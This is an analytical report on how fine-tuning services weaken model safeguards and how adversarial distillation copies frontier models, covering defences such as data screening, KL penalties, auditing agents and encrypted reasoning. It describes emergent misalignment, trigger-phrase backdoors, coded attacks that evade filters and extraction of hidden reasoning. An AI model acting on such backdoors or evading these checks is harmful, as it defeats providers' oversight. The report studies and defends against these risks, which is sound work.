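Both models are now very old, but later work has found the same problem. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 tuned versions of two other models. An agent's resistance to prompt injection is also learned, so fine-tuning might weaken it too. For the accounts agent, that would be worse than losing refusals, because strangers write to it every day, while the clerk is unlikely to ask it for a forged invoice.

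Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, concludes in a policy brief that offering a fine-tuning service brings closed models much closer in risk to models whose weights anyone can download. This is fair with respect to the model's refusals, but it understates what the provider can still do. The provider sees the training data and can test the fine-tuned model, filter its answers and switch it off.

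### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects that the training data never mentions. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples. In each, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without saying so. The researchers then asked the tuned model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers contained dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humans.

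| Training data | Misaligned answers to eight selected questions |
|---|---|
| None (the original GPT-4o) | 0% |
| Code with hidden flaws | About 20% |
| The same flawed code, but the user asks for it for a security class | About 0% |
| Secure code | About 0% |
| Flawed code only when a trigger phrase appears, secure code otherwise | About 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

The rate for the model trained on hidden flaws was about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance. This model still refused most openly harmful requests, so its problem was different from the loss of refusals that Qi and colleagues found, and a test that only counts refusals could miss the problem.

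The security-class result suggests that the flawed code alone doesn't cause the change. The model may be learning what kind of assistant would write such answers. An assistant that secretly gives a trusting user flawed code is malicious, while one that provides it on request for a security class is helpful. A company that trains a model on its own old code could in principle cause some of the same change by accident, though the effect would probably be weaker if only a few examples had flaws.

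### Vetting customers and screening their data

A provider can turn down a customer before looking at any training data. OpenAI's current rules are in effect a crude form of vetting, since only organisations with a record of using tuned models can still train new ones. Such limits make it harder for a banned attacker to start again with a new account, but they don't help when an honest customer weakens a model's safeguards by accident.

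Early safeguards therefore consist mostly of screening the training data. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written for GPT-4-era models, describes an automatic check for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If the data contains content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails this check. Naming the categories helps honest customers fix their files, but it also gives attackers some feedback. None of the four categories covers fraud, hacking or Betley's flawed code.

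Screening also blocks legitimate work. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe when they tried to fine-tune several newer models. The customer had checked every entry with OpenAI's public moderation model at a very sensitive setting and found nothing, and the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. This is one customer's account, but it shows how hard it can be to fix a file when the rejection message doesn't identify the examples at fault.

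Even a filter that judged every example correctly could approve a harmful dataset, because a model learns from what the examples have in common. Each example pushes the model's weights slightly, and training adds up the pushes. Suppose each example contributes a consistent push of 0.02 units towards refusing less, plus a random push of about 1 unit that is equally likely to increase or reduce refusals. In a single example, the random push is 50 times as large and hides the consistent one. Over 10,000 examples, the consistent pushes add up to 200 units. The random ones mostly cancel out and typically leave about 100, because their total grows only with the square root of the number of examples. The dataset as a whole now pushes the model towards refusing less, although no single example looked suspicious.

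Real training is more complicated, since the effect of each example depends on the ones before it, but Betley's experiment supports the general point. A reviewer might reasonably let one insecure program through as a common mistake, but 6,000 of them with no warning to the user form a pattern. The security-class version contained the same code and did not have the same effect, so a filter that checked only the code could not have told the two datasets apart.

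### Constraining what the model learns

The provider can also change the training itself, most simply by mixing examples of good refusals into the customer's data so that fine-tuning keeps reinforcing them. Too few examples may not protect the refusals, and too many could make the model refuse ordinary work.

Another approach penalises the tuned model for moving away from the original on a set of safety prompts. The service then looks for the weights θ that make this total as small as possible:

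L(θ) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) + λ · (1/m) Σⱼ KL( p₀(· | sⱼ) ‖ p_θ(· | sⱼ) )

The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. The customer has uploaded n examples, each with a request xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the tuned model gives that answer. The term shrinks as the model gets better at reproducing the customer's answers.

The second term covers m safety prompts, s₁ to s_m, which the provider chooses and the customer never sees. The original model is p₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the tuned model's probabilities for its possible answers differ from the original's, and is zero if they are the same. λ sets the weight given to this difference. If λ is zero, the service does ordinary fine-tuning, and if λ is very large, the model hardly changes on the safety prompts.

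To see how the penalty behaves, treat every answer to a safety prompt as either a refusal or a harmful reply, and suppose the original model refuses 99% of the time. If the tuned model refuses 98% of the time, the divergence is

0.99 · ln(0.99/0.98) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.02) ≈ 0.003.

If the model refuses only 50% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.64, roughly 200 times as much. The penalty for small changes is close to zero, so the model can still learn the account codes, but the penalty for a large drop in refusals is high.

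The protection depends on what the safety prompts cover. If they cover only weapons, the model could still become more willing to help with fraud. The provider could include everyday questions like Betley's to guard against broader changes, but it can't list everything a model might be asked. The penalty can also interfere with legitimate work. A security company that wants to teach a model to analyse malicious software needs it to answer questions that resemble the safety prompts. The provider also has to run the training itself, because anyone who has the weights can leave out the second term.

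### Testing the tuned model before release

The provider can test a fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. Microsoft simulates conversations with the model, scores its answers in the same four categories, and withholds it if it produces too much harmful content. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, which protects the customer's data but leaves investigators less to compare across fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI's *Safety checks* says that the company checks all fine-tuned models for safety.

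These tests can give different results for the same data. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another post on OpenAI's forum, a customer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed, even though an earlier version trained on the same dataset with the same settings had passed. The dataset contained questions about analysing data and plans for answering them. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again.

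Some inconsistency is unavoidable because a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a provider asks 200 test questions and rejects any model that gives more than six harmful answers, or 3%. By chance, the test would reject an acceptable model with a true rate of 2% about 11% of the time, and pass an unacceptable one with a true rate of 5% about 12% of the time. If an attacker could submit ten models with a 5% rate, at least one would pass about 73% of the time. Asking more questions would reduce both errors, and the provider should also count how often each customer's jobs fail.

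A fixed test can also miss bad behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. In Betley's trigger experiment, the model behaved almost perfectly without the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have approved the model. But many of the training examples contained the phrase, so a tester who read the data could have found it.

### Auditing agents

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that does this kind of investigation. It can read the customer's dataset and query the original and tuned models. If something in the data looks odd, the agent can write questions to test it, compare the two models' answers, and give the job a risk score. The agent doesn't need access to the models' internal calculations.

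The researchers tested the agent on eight kinds of attack from earlier research and on five harmless fine-tuned models, in more than 1,400 audits. It caught about 50% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, which was better than other detectors. These included some that used coded text to get past ordinary screening. With only five harmless models, the test is weak evidence of what the false-positive rate would be on a service with thousands of customers, whose data would be far more varied. The agent also had trouble with honest customers' models that had accidentally become slightly less safe.

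When malicious tuning jobs are rare, most of the jobs the agent flags can be harmless, as with classifiers on ordinary traffic. Suppose a provider receives 10,000 jobs, ten of them malicious. The agent would flag five of those and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be correct. Blocking every flagged job automatically would be unfair to many customers. But people could review all 105 flagged jobs, which would be impossible with millions of daily requests.

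The five attacks the detector missed are the bigger problem. The researchers say that attackers can still often evade it and may design new attacks to fool it, and that audits need to become cheaper before providers can use them routinely. They don't consider it ready for production. Until it improves, it makes more sense as an extra check than as the basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

### Filters that tuning cannot change

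In July 2025, the research organisation FAR.AI and colleagues reported that they had removed the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' moderated fine-tuning services. Since then, OpenAI has restricted its service and set a date to close it, and the last Claude model that AWS listed for fine-tuning has been retired, which leaves attackers fewer models to tune. It is unclear whether either change was a response to the research, because OpenAI gives no reason for its decision and AWS routinely retires old models. Google has continued to add models to its service.

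A provider that keeps offering fine-tuning can run its classifiers separately from the tuned model. The customer's training doesn't change the classifiers' weights, so they can still block the answer if the tuned model complies with a request for help with a weapon.

The filters that use the least compute may not be fully separate from the model, however. Fine-tuning changes the internal activations that the probe in Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ relies on, so a probe trained on the original model might be less accurate on a tuned one. The provider would have to retest the probe on each tuned model, or spend more compute on a separate classifier that uses only the text.

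A separate classifier can assess only text it can interpret, and the coded attacks in the auditing research exploited this limit. It also covers only the subjects it was built for, so a filter for weapons requests would not detect that a model had started writing insecure code.

Providers can supplement the filters by tracking who sends the requests. Since November 2026, Google has let companies that build products on Gemini attach an anonymous identifier for each of their users, so it can act against one abusive user instead of the whole company. OpenAI uses similar identifiers to block people whose biology or chemistry requests look suspicious. But it says it can't currently unblock an individual identifier, so a researcher blocked by mistake may have no easy way to regain access.

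Fine-tuning also doesn't remove the limits on tools. If the manufacturer's training on account codes made its agent easier to fool, the bank would still enforce the same daily payment cap.

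## How distillation copies a model's abilities, and who has done it

A provider can filter a fine-tuned model's answers or switch the model off, but it can't do either to a student model that someone else trains on its model's answers and runs on their own computers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation, but both can use the same training methods.

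### Two ways to train the student

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean defined distillation in 2015. Maxim AI's *Is AI Distillation Theft or Just How Knowledge Evolves?* explains that the student model in their method learns to match the teacher model's full output distribution, the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token.

Suppose the teacher has to continue the sentence "This invoice is". It gives "overdue" 60%, "unpaid" 30%, "wrong" 9% and "purple" 1%. A student that sees only the chosen word learns that "overdue" is a good continuation. A student that sees all four numbers also learns that "unpaid" is a reasonable alternative and "purple" is nearly nonsense. At each position in the text, training tries to minimise

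L = −Σᵥ p_T(v) · log p_θ(v),

where v runs over all the tokens the models know, p_T(v) is the teacher's probability for that token and p_θ(v) is the student's. The total is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Hinton and colleagues also flattened the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the training software takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The four words then get about 45%, 32%, 17% and 6%, so the less likely ones have more influence on the student's training.

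This method suits a developer that is shrinking its own model and can read all the teacher's probabilities. A competitor with an ordinary account mostly gets text, but it can send many requests, save the answers and train the student to reproduce them. Training then minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss from the previous section, −(1/n) Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ), except that the teacher wrote the answers yᵢ. The two methods are closely related, because the competitor can estimate the probabilities it can't see by sampling repeatedly, although this takes many more requests. If it sampled the invoice sentence a thousand times, "overdue" would appear about 600 times and "purple" about 10.

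A known weakness of imitation is that the student trains on the teacher's text but later has to continue its own, so a mistake may put it in a situation the teacher's answers never covered. Even so, imitating reasoning traces (the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers) has worked very well for small students, according to TheSequence, a newsletter on AI research. One student with 32 billion parameters began solving competition mathematics, and another with 7 billion began checking its own work. This is probably because the traces contain false starts and corrections, so the student also trains on examples of recovering from mistakes.

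### The teacher as grader and task writer

A competitor can also use the teacher as the grader in reinforcement learning. The student might write five explanations of why an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, and the teacher might score each one against a list of criteria. Training on these scores teaches the student to meet the teacher's standards without copying its sentences.

The teacher can write the practice tasks too. A useful programming task consists of a broken program and tests that pass only when someone has fixed it. Once the competitor has the task, the student can attempt it thousands of times without further requests to the teacher. Because the tests grade each attempt, the student could in principle become better at such tasks than the teacher.

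Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had Claude grade answers against written criteria, and that some of those copying Claude wanted tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning.

### What transfers and what doesn't

The student most easily learns abilities whose steps appear in full in the teacher's text, such as working through a calculation or reading files and running tests in the order a programmer would. Copiers also want these abilities most. Anthropic says the campaigns it found concentrated on coding, tool use, data analysis and logical reasoning.

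Exact reasoning traces seem to be more useful for training than summaries. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that OpenAI trained student models on programming and defensive security work, and those that learned from exact traces did better than those that learned from summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. The gap may close with more, since Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that approximate traces can be as useful as full ones after more reinforcement learning.

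General reasoning may also carry over to subjects the copier never asked about. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about either.

Facts transfer less reliably, because the student ends up with only the facts it already knew and those that appear in the teacher's answers. More data doesn't always help. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the outputs of some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse.

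Distillation can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. The developer's classifiers, account checks and bans are separate from the model, so copying its answers doesn't copy them. Refusals are part of the answers, but whoever is copying the model can delete them from the training data or ask only about subjects the teacher doesn't refuse. A training set of 100,000 programming answers, for example, would give the student few examples of the teacher refusing requests for weapons.

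A distilled model isn't necessarily unsafe, because whoever distills it can add safeguards. But Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that distilled models have lacked safeguards in proportion to their abilities. Anthropic competes with the companies it is criticising, and outsiders would need to test each model to confirm its claim.

### The first accusations

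Suspicion of DeepSeek goes back to 2024. Just Security, a law and policy journal, writes that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. After DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks claimed there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models.

The accusations became more detailed in February 2026. On 12 February, OpenAI sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on its models and those of other developers, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). That month, Google published a report on distillation and other hostile uses of AI, which Toner (2026) cited in testimony to the US Senate.

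On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's share was small but varied. Besides the grading, it asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. It also asked for censor-friendly replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects.

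Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary business would rarely send millions of repetitive requests aimed at the same few skills, though it might also upgrade quickly.

### Transfer stations and bought transcripts

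Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Copiers therefore go through resellers, which sell access to a model through their own accounts. People in the Chinese grey market call these services transfer stations.

A transfer station relays its customers' requests to Claude and returns the answers. To get access, it opens thousands of accounts with false names and fake or stolen payment cards, or uses API keys stolen from real customers. The developer sees which account sent a request but may not know who wrote it. If the developer bans the account, the station switches to another. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

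Some copiers collect other people's conversations with a model instead of sending their own requests. A reseller handles both the questions and the answers, so it can save and sell them. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts from data vendors who had got them from apps and from routing services, which pass a customer's requests on to different models. Banning every account SenseTime owned would not stop these purchases. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from MiniMax, and Anthropic infers that the service exists to collect training data.

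Other companies used their own customers' requests. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as their own models', and saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi, a phone maker that also develops AI models, answered its customers with its own model but later replayed their conversations through Claude.

These practices exposed private information to a company the customers hadn't chosen. One engineer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model revealed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. If the manufacturer with the accounts agent bought cheap model access from an unfamiliar reseller, its suppliers' invoices and bank details could end up in someone's training data.

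### Larger campaigns in the summer of 2026

On 10 June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that they used almost 25,000 accounts.

In its September threat report, Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July, the largest campaign it had measured. The 151 million and 28.8 million totals shouldn't be added together, because both include May and the first days of June. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in that overlap, more than 122 million would remain for the following 56 days, about 2.2 million a day. Anthropic may also have found earlier traffic that it had missed in June.

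Alibaba used the exchanges to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, according to Anthropic. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Some accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it is hard to assign a reseller's account to one company.

The September report names seven Chinese companies. Besides Alibaba, it attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July, over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Zhipu in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. It gives no totals for SenseTime and MiniMax.

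The number of exchanges per account indicates how suspicious a single account would have looked, but only if both figures cover the same period. The table therefore pairs only figures that do. Dividing Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by its 3,500 accounts would give a misleading figure of about 43,000 each, because the 3,500 were the accounts in use at the campaign's daily peak.

| Activity | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account | Per account per day |
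|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 | Unknown |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| Alibaba, daily peak | 1 day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 | About 860 |
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 | About 6 |
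| Zhipu, cleaning up copied reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | About 2,800 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 270 | About 13 |

At Alibaba's peak, the average account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. That is unusual for a person but possible for a coding agent, which may send hundreds of requests a day. Moonshot's accounts averaged about six requests a day, fewer than many office workers send. A per-account limit strict enough to catch them would also block many ordinary users, so the developer has to detect that thousands of accounts are working together.

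In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, OpenAI also reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which it traced back to the first week of July. OpenAI said that the operators got the models to reproduce the reasoning in their answers, without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. The operators therefore copied protected material through the same channel that honest customers use.

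### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report.

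According to the advisory, the companies spread requests across the developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and resellers, and switched automatically when one route was blocked. They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, which made the data cheaper. The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development and recommend countermeasures to US developers.

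Some of the advisory's details conflict with model release dates. It claims that DeepSeek copied twelve models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, a general-purpose model. Four of the twelve came out in the second half of 2025: Grok 4 in July, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, came out too late to fit the advisory's dates, even if July counts as mid-2025.

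The original V3 came out in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before most of the listed models existed. DeepSeek updated both during 2025, so the agencies may mean later versions, or they may have the end date wrong. The version matters because the agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading for leaving out the cost of the distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the original V3, to which GPT-4 and GPT-4o could have contributed, but not Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 or the newer models.

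The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download and adapt. Training on its answers doesn't require a fake account or break the rules of a paid service, so a list of thefts shouldn't include the model without an explanation.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In the August 2026 post *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes from the release dates that Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, since Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only in June. The only attempt to distill Fable 5 that Anthropic's September report describes was by Zhipu, which wanted the model's hacking skills and gave up because of the safeguards. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, but their claim is weak on the public record.

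These errors don't undermine the main accusation, but they make the advisory a poor guide to which model was copied into which.

### Evidence of harvesting

The evidence that several Chinese companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale is fairly strong. Anthropic matched network addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests, and compared the MiniMax campaign with MiniMax's public product plans. Request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Other companies had seen some of the same groups on their own platforms.

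Outsiders can't check most of this, because the logs are private and contain other people's conversations. The advisory adds the authority of three agencies, but it isn't fully independent if the agencies relied on information from the developers. Anthropic says it shares technical evidence with the authorities.

Anthropic also has reasons to want these accusations believed. It competes with the accused companies and supports limits on the sale of advanced chips to China. If Chinese models are good because they copied American ones, their progress is no longer evidence that the chip limits have failed. In a related argument, *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one way China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power. These interests are more a reason to look carefully at how the companies count than to think they invented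 the campaigns.

The exchange counts cover several kinds of use, and not every exchange becomes a training example. Anthropic attributed roughly 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, most of them for cleaning up data Zhipu had already copied. Moonshot saved at least some of the requests it forwarded, but perhaps not all. An agent may also need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task, so 151 million exchanges could represent only a few million completed tasks.

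### How much the students gained

Evidence that a company collected answers doesn't show how much the answers improved its model. Measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data. Only the accused companies could do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

The indirect evidence is suggestive. Some Chinese models have introduced themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. That shows exposure to Claude's text, but a model can pick up a name from a small part of its data. Anthropic's research found that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes a large benefit plausible, although Anthropic's student model wasn't Qwen or Kimi. The agencies infer from the campaigns' size and sophistication that distillation is central, but a company may collect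 far more data than it uses if the data is cheap.

In Interconnects, Lambert gives the most concrete public estimate of how much data Moonshot and MiniMax collected in the campaigns reported in February. At an assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total is 150 to 400 billion tokens. The corresponding set of training examples for Olmo 3 had 20 billion, so the two companies could have collected roughly 8 to 20 times as much, enough to meaningfully improve a model.

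By August, Lambert thought distillation was becoming less important. In this account, copied answers mainly help at the start of the later training stages, when a developer teaches a model the basic pattern of a new kind of task, such as advanced physics, where American models are far ahead. The long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for more of the final performance than it used to. Using the best models as graders throughout that process would cost too much and give unreliable scores. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and developers of open models have sometimes got better results from a smaller one. Some of these smaller models are free to download.

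Lambert's argument draws on experience of training models, and it usefully corrects the idea that a competitor can simply download another company's abilities. But his claim that DeepSeek made very little use of Claude in reinforcement learning is already out of date. It fitted the 150,000 exchanges known at the time. A few weeks later, Anthropic reported 12.1 million exchanges by DeepSeek in two weeks of July, about 80 times as many. Not all of these were for reinforcement learning, but the effort had clearly grown.

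Zhipu's campaign also fits Lambert's description of where distillation helps most, since the company was using it to catch up in one particular skill. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu gave hacking exercises to another American developer's best model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade the answers.

In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American AI. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also expected the abilities of distilled models to prove fragile as developers got better at stopping the practice. These two claims are somewhat in tension. Blocking distillation should noticeably slow the Chinese companies if copying is the core of their work, but if Lambert is right, they will keep improving at nearly the same pace. The next few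 generations of Chinese models may therefore be better evidence of how much these companies rely on copying than the exchange counts are.

For now, it seems likely that distillation saved these companies time and money, especially in programming and agent tasks, but that they still did most of the work of building a competitive model themselves.

### Whether it is wrong

Chinese commentators have mostly defended the practice. In June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute. Tian attributed the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and accused Anthropic of kicking away the ladder to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian also pointed out that companies throughout the industry use distillation. Alibaba had not responded to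 the newspaper's request for comment.

Tian is right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic agrees. But that doesn't address the accusation that companies used false identities and stolen payment cards to get the data. SenseTime itself was among the companies Anthropic accused three months later.

A harder objection, from critics in the United States, is that American developers also trained their models on other people's work without asking. Thousands of authors accused Anthropic of downloading their books from pirate libraries. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to Fortune (2026). Maxim AI argues that it is difficult to distinguish illicit extraction from the way the whole field works.

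The comparison weakens Anthropic's claim to moral superiority, but it doesn't make the two practices equally acceptable or excuse either of them. How the material was obtained matters in both cases, since the authors objected to pirated copies and Anthropic objects to fraudulent accounts. A company that bought access under its own name and trained on the answers would still break Anthropic's terms of service, but it wouldn't be using stolen cards or deceiving customers. Whether that alone should be illegal is much less clear.

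American law doesn't settle the question. LawAI, a legal research organisation, explains that trade secret law protects information only if its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret, but anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary answers. The strongest argument for protecting the answers anyway is that thousands of coordinated accounts can reveal more about a model than an ordinary customer could learn. LawAI adds that the case would be different if copiers obtained complete reasoning traces that the developer keeps private. Anthropic and OpenAI both now say this has happened, which should give them a stronger case for those traces than for the answers.

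The developers have asked the US government for help, and officials have threatened sanctions against Chinese companies. Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks there is also a technical solution.

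## Making distillation harder and easier to detect

Distillation may have a technical solution, as Brockman claims, but that solution can't be a security boundary, because copiers and honest customers use the same interface and both receive answers that could train a student model. A developer can still hide the most useful part of the output, look for accounts that work together, alter answers so that they teach a student less, or mark them so that the mark shows up in the student. Each measure makes copying harder but also has some drawback for honest customers.

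### Hiding the reasoning

When the accounts agent finds that an invoice is $40 higher than its purchase order, the model might suspect a delivery charge, look for one in the contract, find none and decide to ask the clerk. The manufacturer mainly needs the decision, but someone copying the model wants the steps that led to it. Xu Chao's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on a Chinese financial news site, reports a test in which student models trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for those trained on summaries.

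Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers. The Claude 4 models return a summary and encrypt the full text, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

The model still needs the full text, because a task may take many requests and each one has to continue from the earlier reasoning. Anthropic lets the customer's software carry that text without being able to read it. Suppose Claude reasons about the $40 and then calls a tool to fetch the supplier's contract. Its reply contains the tool call and a "thinking block" with an encrypted copy of the reasoning. The harness fetches the contract and sends it to Anthropic with the earlier conversation and the unchanged block. Anthropic's servers decrypt the block, and Claude continues from where it stopped.

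Encryption keeps the customer from reading the reasoning block directly, but its contents are still part of the model's input and can affect the output. In 2026, researchers recovered hidden reasoning from commercial models, and the providers then deployed mitigations.

### Tying the reasoning to one conversation

One of these mitigations makes a thinking block useless outside the conversation that produced it. Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* describes the checks, and developer documentation with the same title explains what happens when a block fails one.

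| What Anthropic checks | If the check fails | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier context: standing instructions, tools and all previous messages | The customer gets an error, or Claude answers without the block if the customer has chosen that option | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for everyone; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since 31 August 2026 |
| The model | Claude answers without the block | Depends on the pair of models; for example, Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's blocks |
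| The account | Claude answers without the block | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 |

One standard way to check the context is to use a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. The server computes the hash of the conversation and seals it in the block with the reasoning. When the block comes back, the server recomputes the hash and compares the two. The customer can add new messages at the end but can't change anything before the block.

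The model check is there because weaker models may also have weaker safeguards. The account check makes harvested conversations less useful, since a copier can't simply continue them from a new account if Anthropic bans the one that produced them. The account check also protects customers, because a stranger who finds a leaked conversation can't use the private information sealed inside its blocks.

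Anthropic applied the context check to new accounts first because it sees the most distillation there. The check also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Otherwise, copiers who already spread their requests across these platforms could have moved to one without the check.

If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's API similarly drops the reasoning that followed it, according to O’Shei. Classifiers also check the model's tool calls for leaked reasoning before the customer receives them.

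In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. At these rates, a copier who wanted 100,000 reasoning traces would need about 185,000 attempts against the older model and 50 million against the newer one. Some kinds of attack may work more often than average, and a copier who found an unusually good method would need far fewer attempts. An internal test can include only the methods its designers thought of, so it could miss such a method.

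The improvement is still valuable, because 50 million attempts would give OpenAI many more chances to notice the copier. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* therefore treats protecting single requests and investigating whole campaigns as defences that reinforce each other.

Even when a model's reasoning is hidden, a student model can learn much from its other outputs. Customers must receive the final answers and tool calls, because the product would be useless without them. A competitor can also have the model grade the student's work or write practice tasks, neither of which requires the exact reasoning trace.

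### Recognising a campaign

In its February report, Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that copiers sent in bulk. It asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. The manufacturer's finance team might send the same prompt. But when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill, the senders are probably building a training set.

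Developers therefore compare accounts with one another. DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic inferred that software was spreading the work among the accounts to get more answers and avoid detection.

Combinations of clues are much stronger evidence than single ones. Suppose one honest account in 1,000 uses a particular prompt template, and a developer finds 200 accounts that share a payment card. If the accounts were unrelated, the developer would expect 0.2 of them on average to use the template, so finding 150 that do rules out coincidence.

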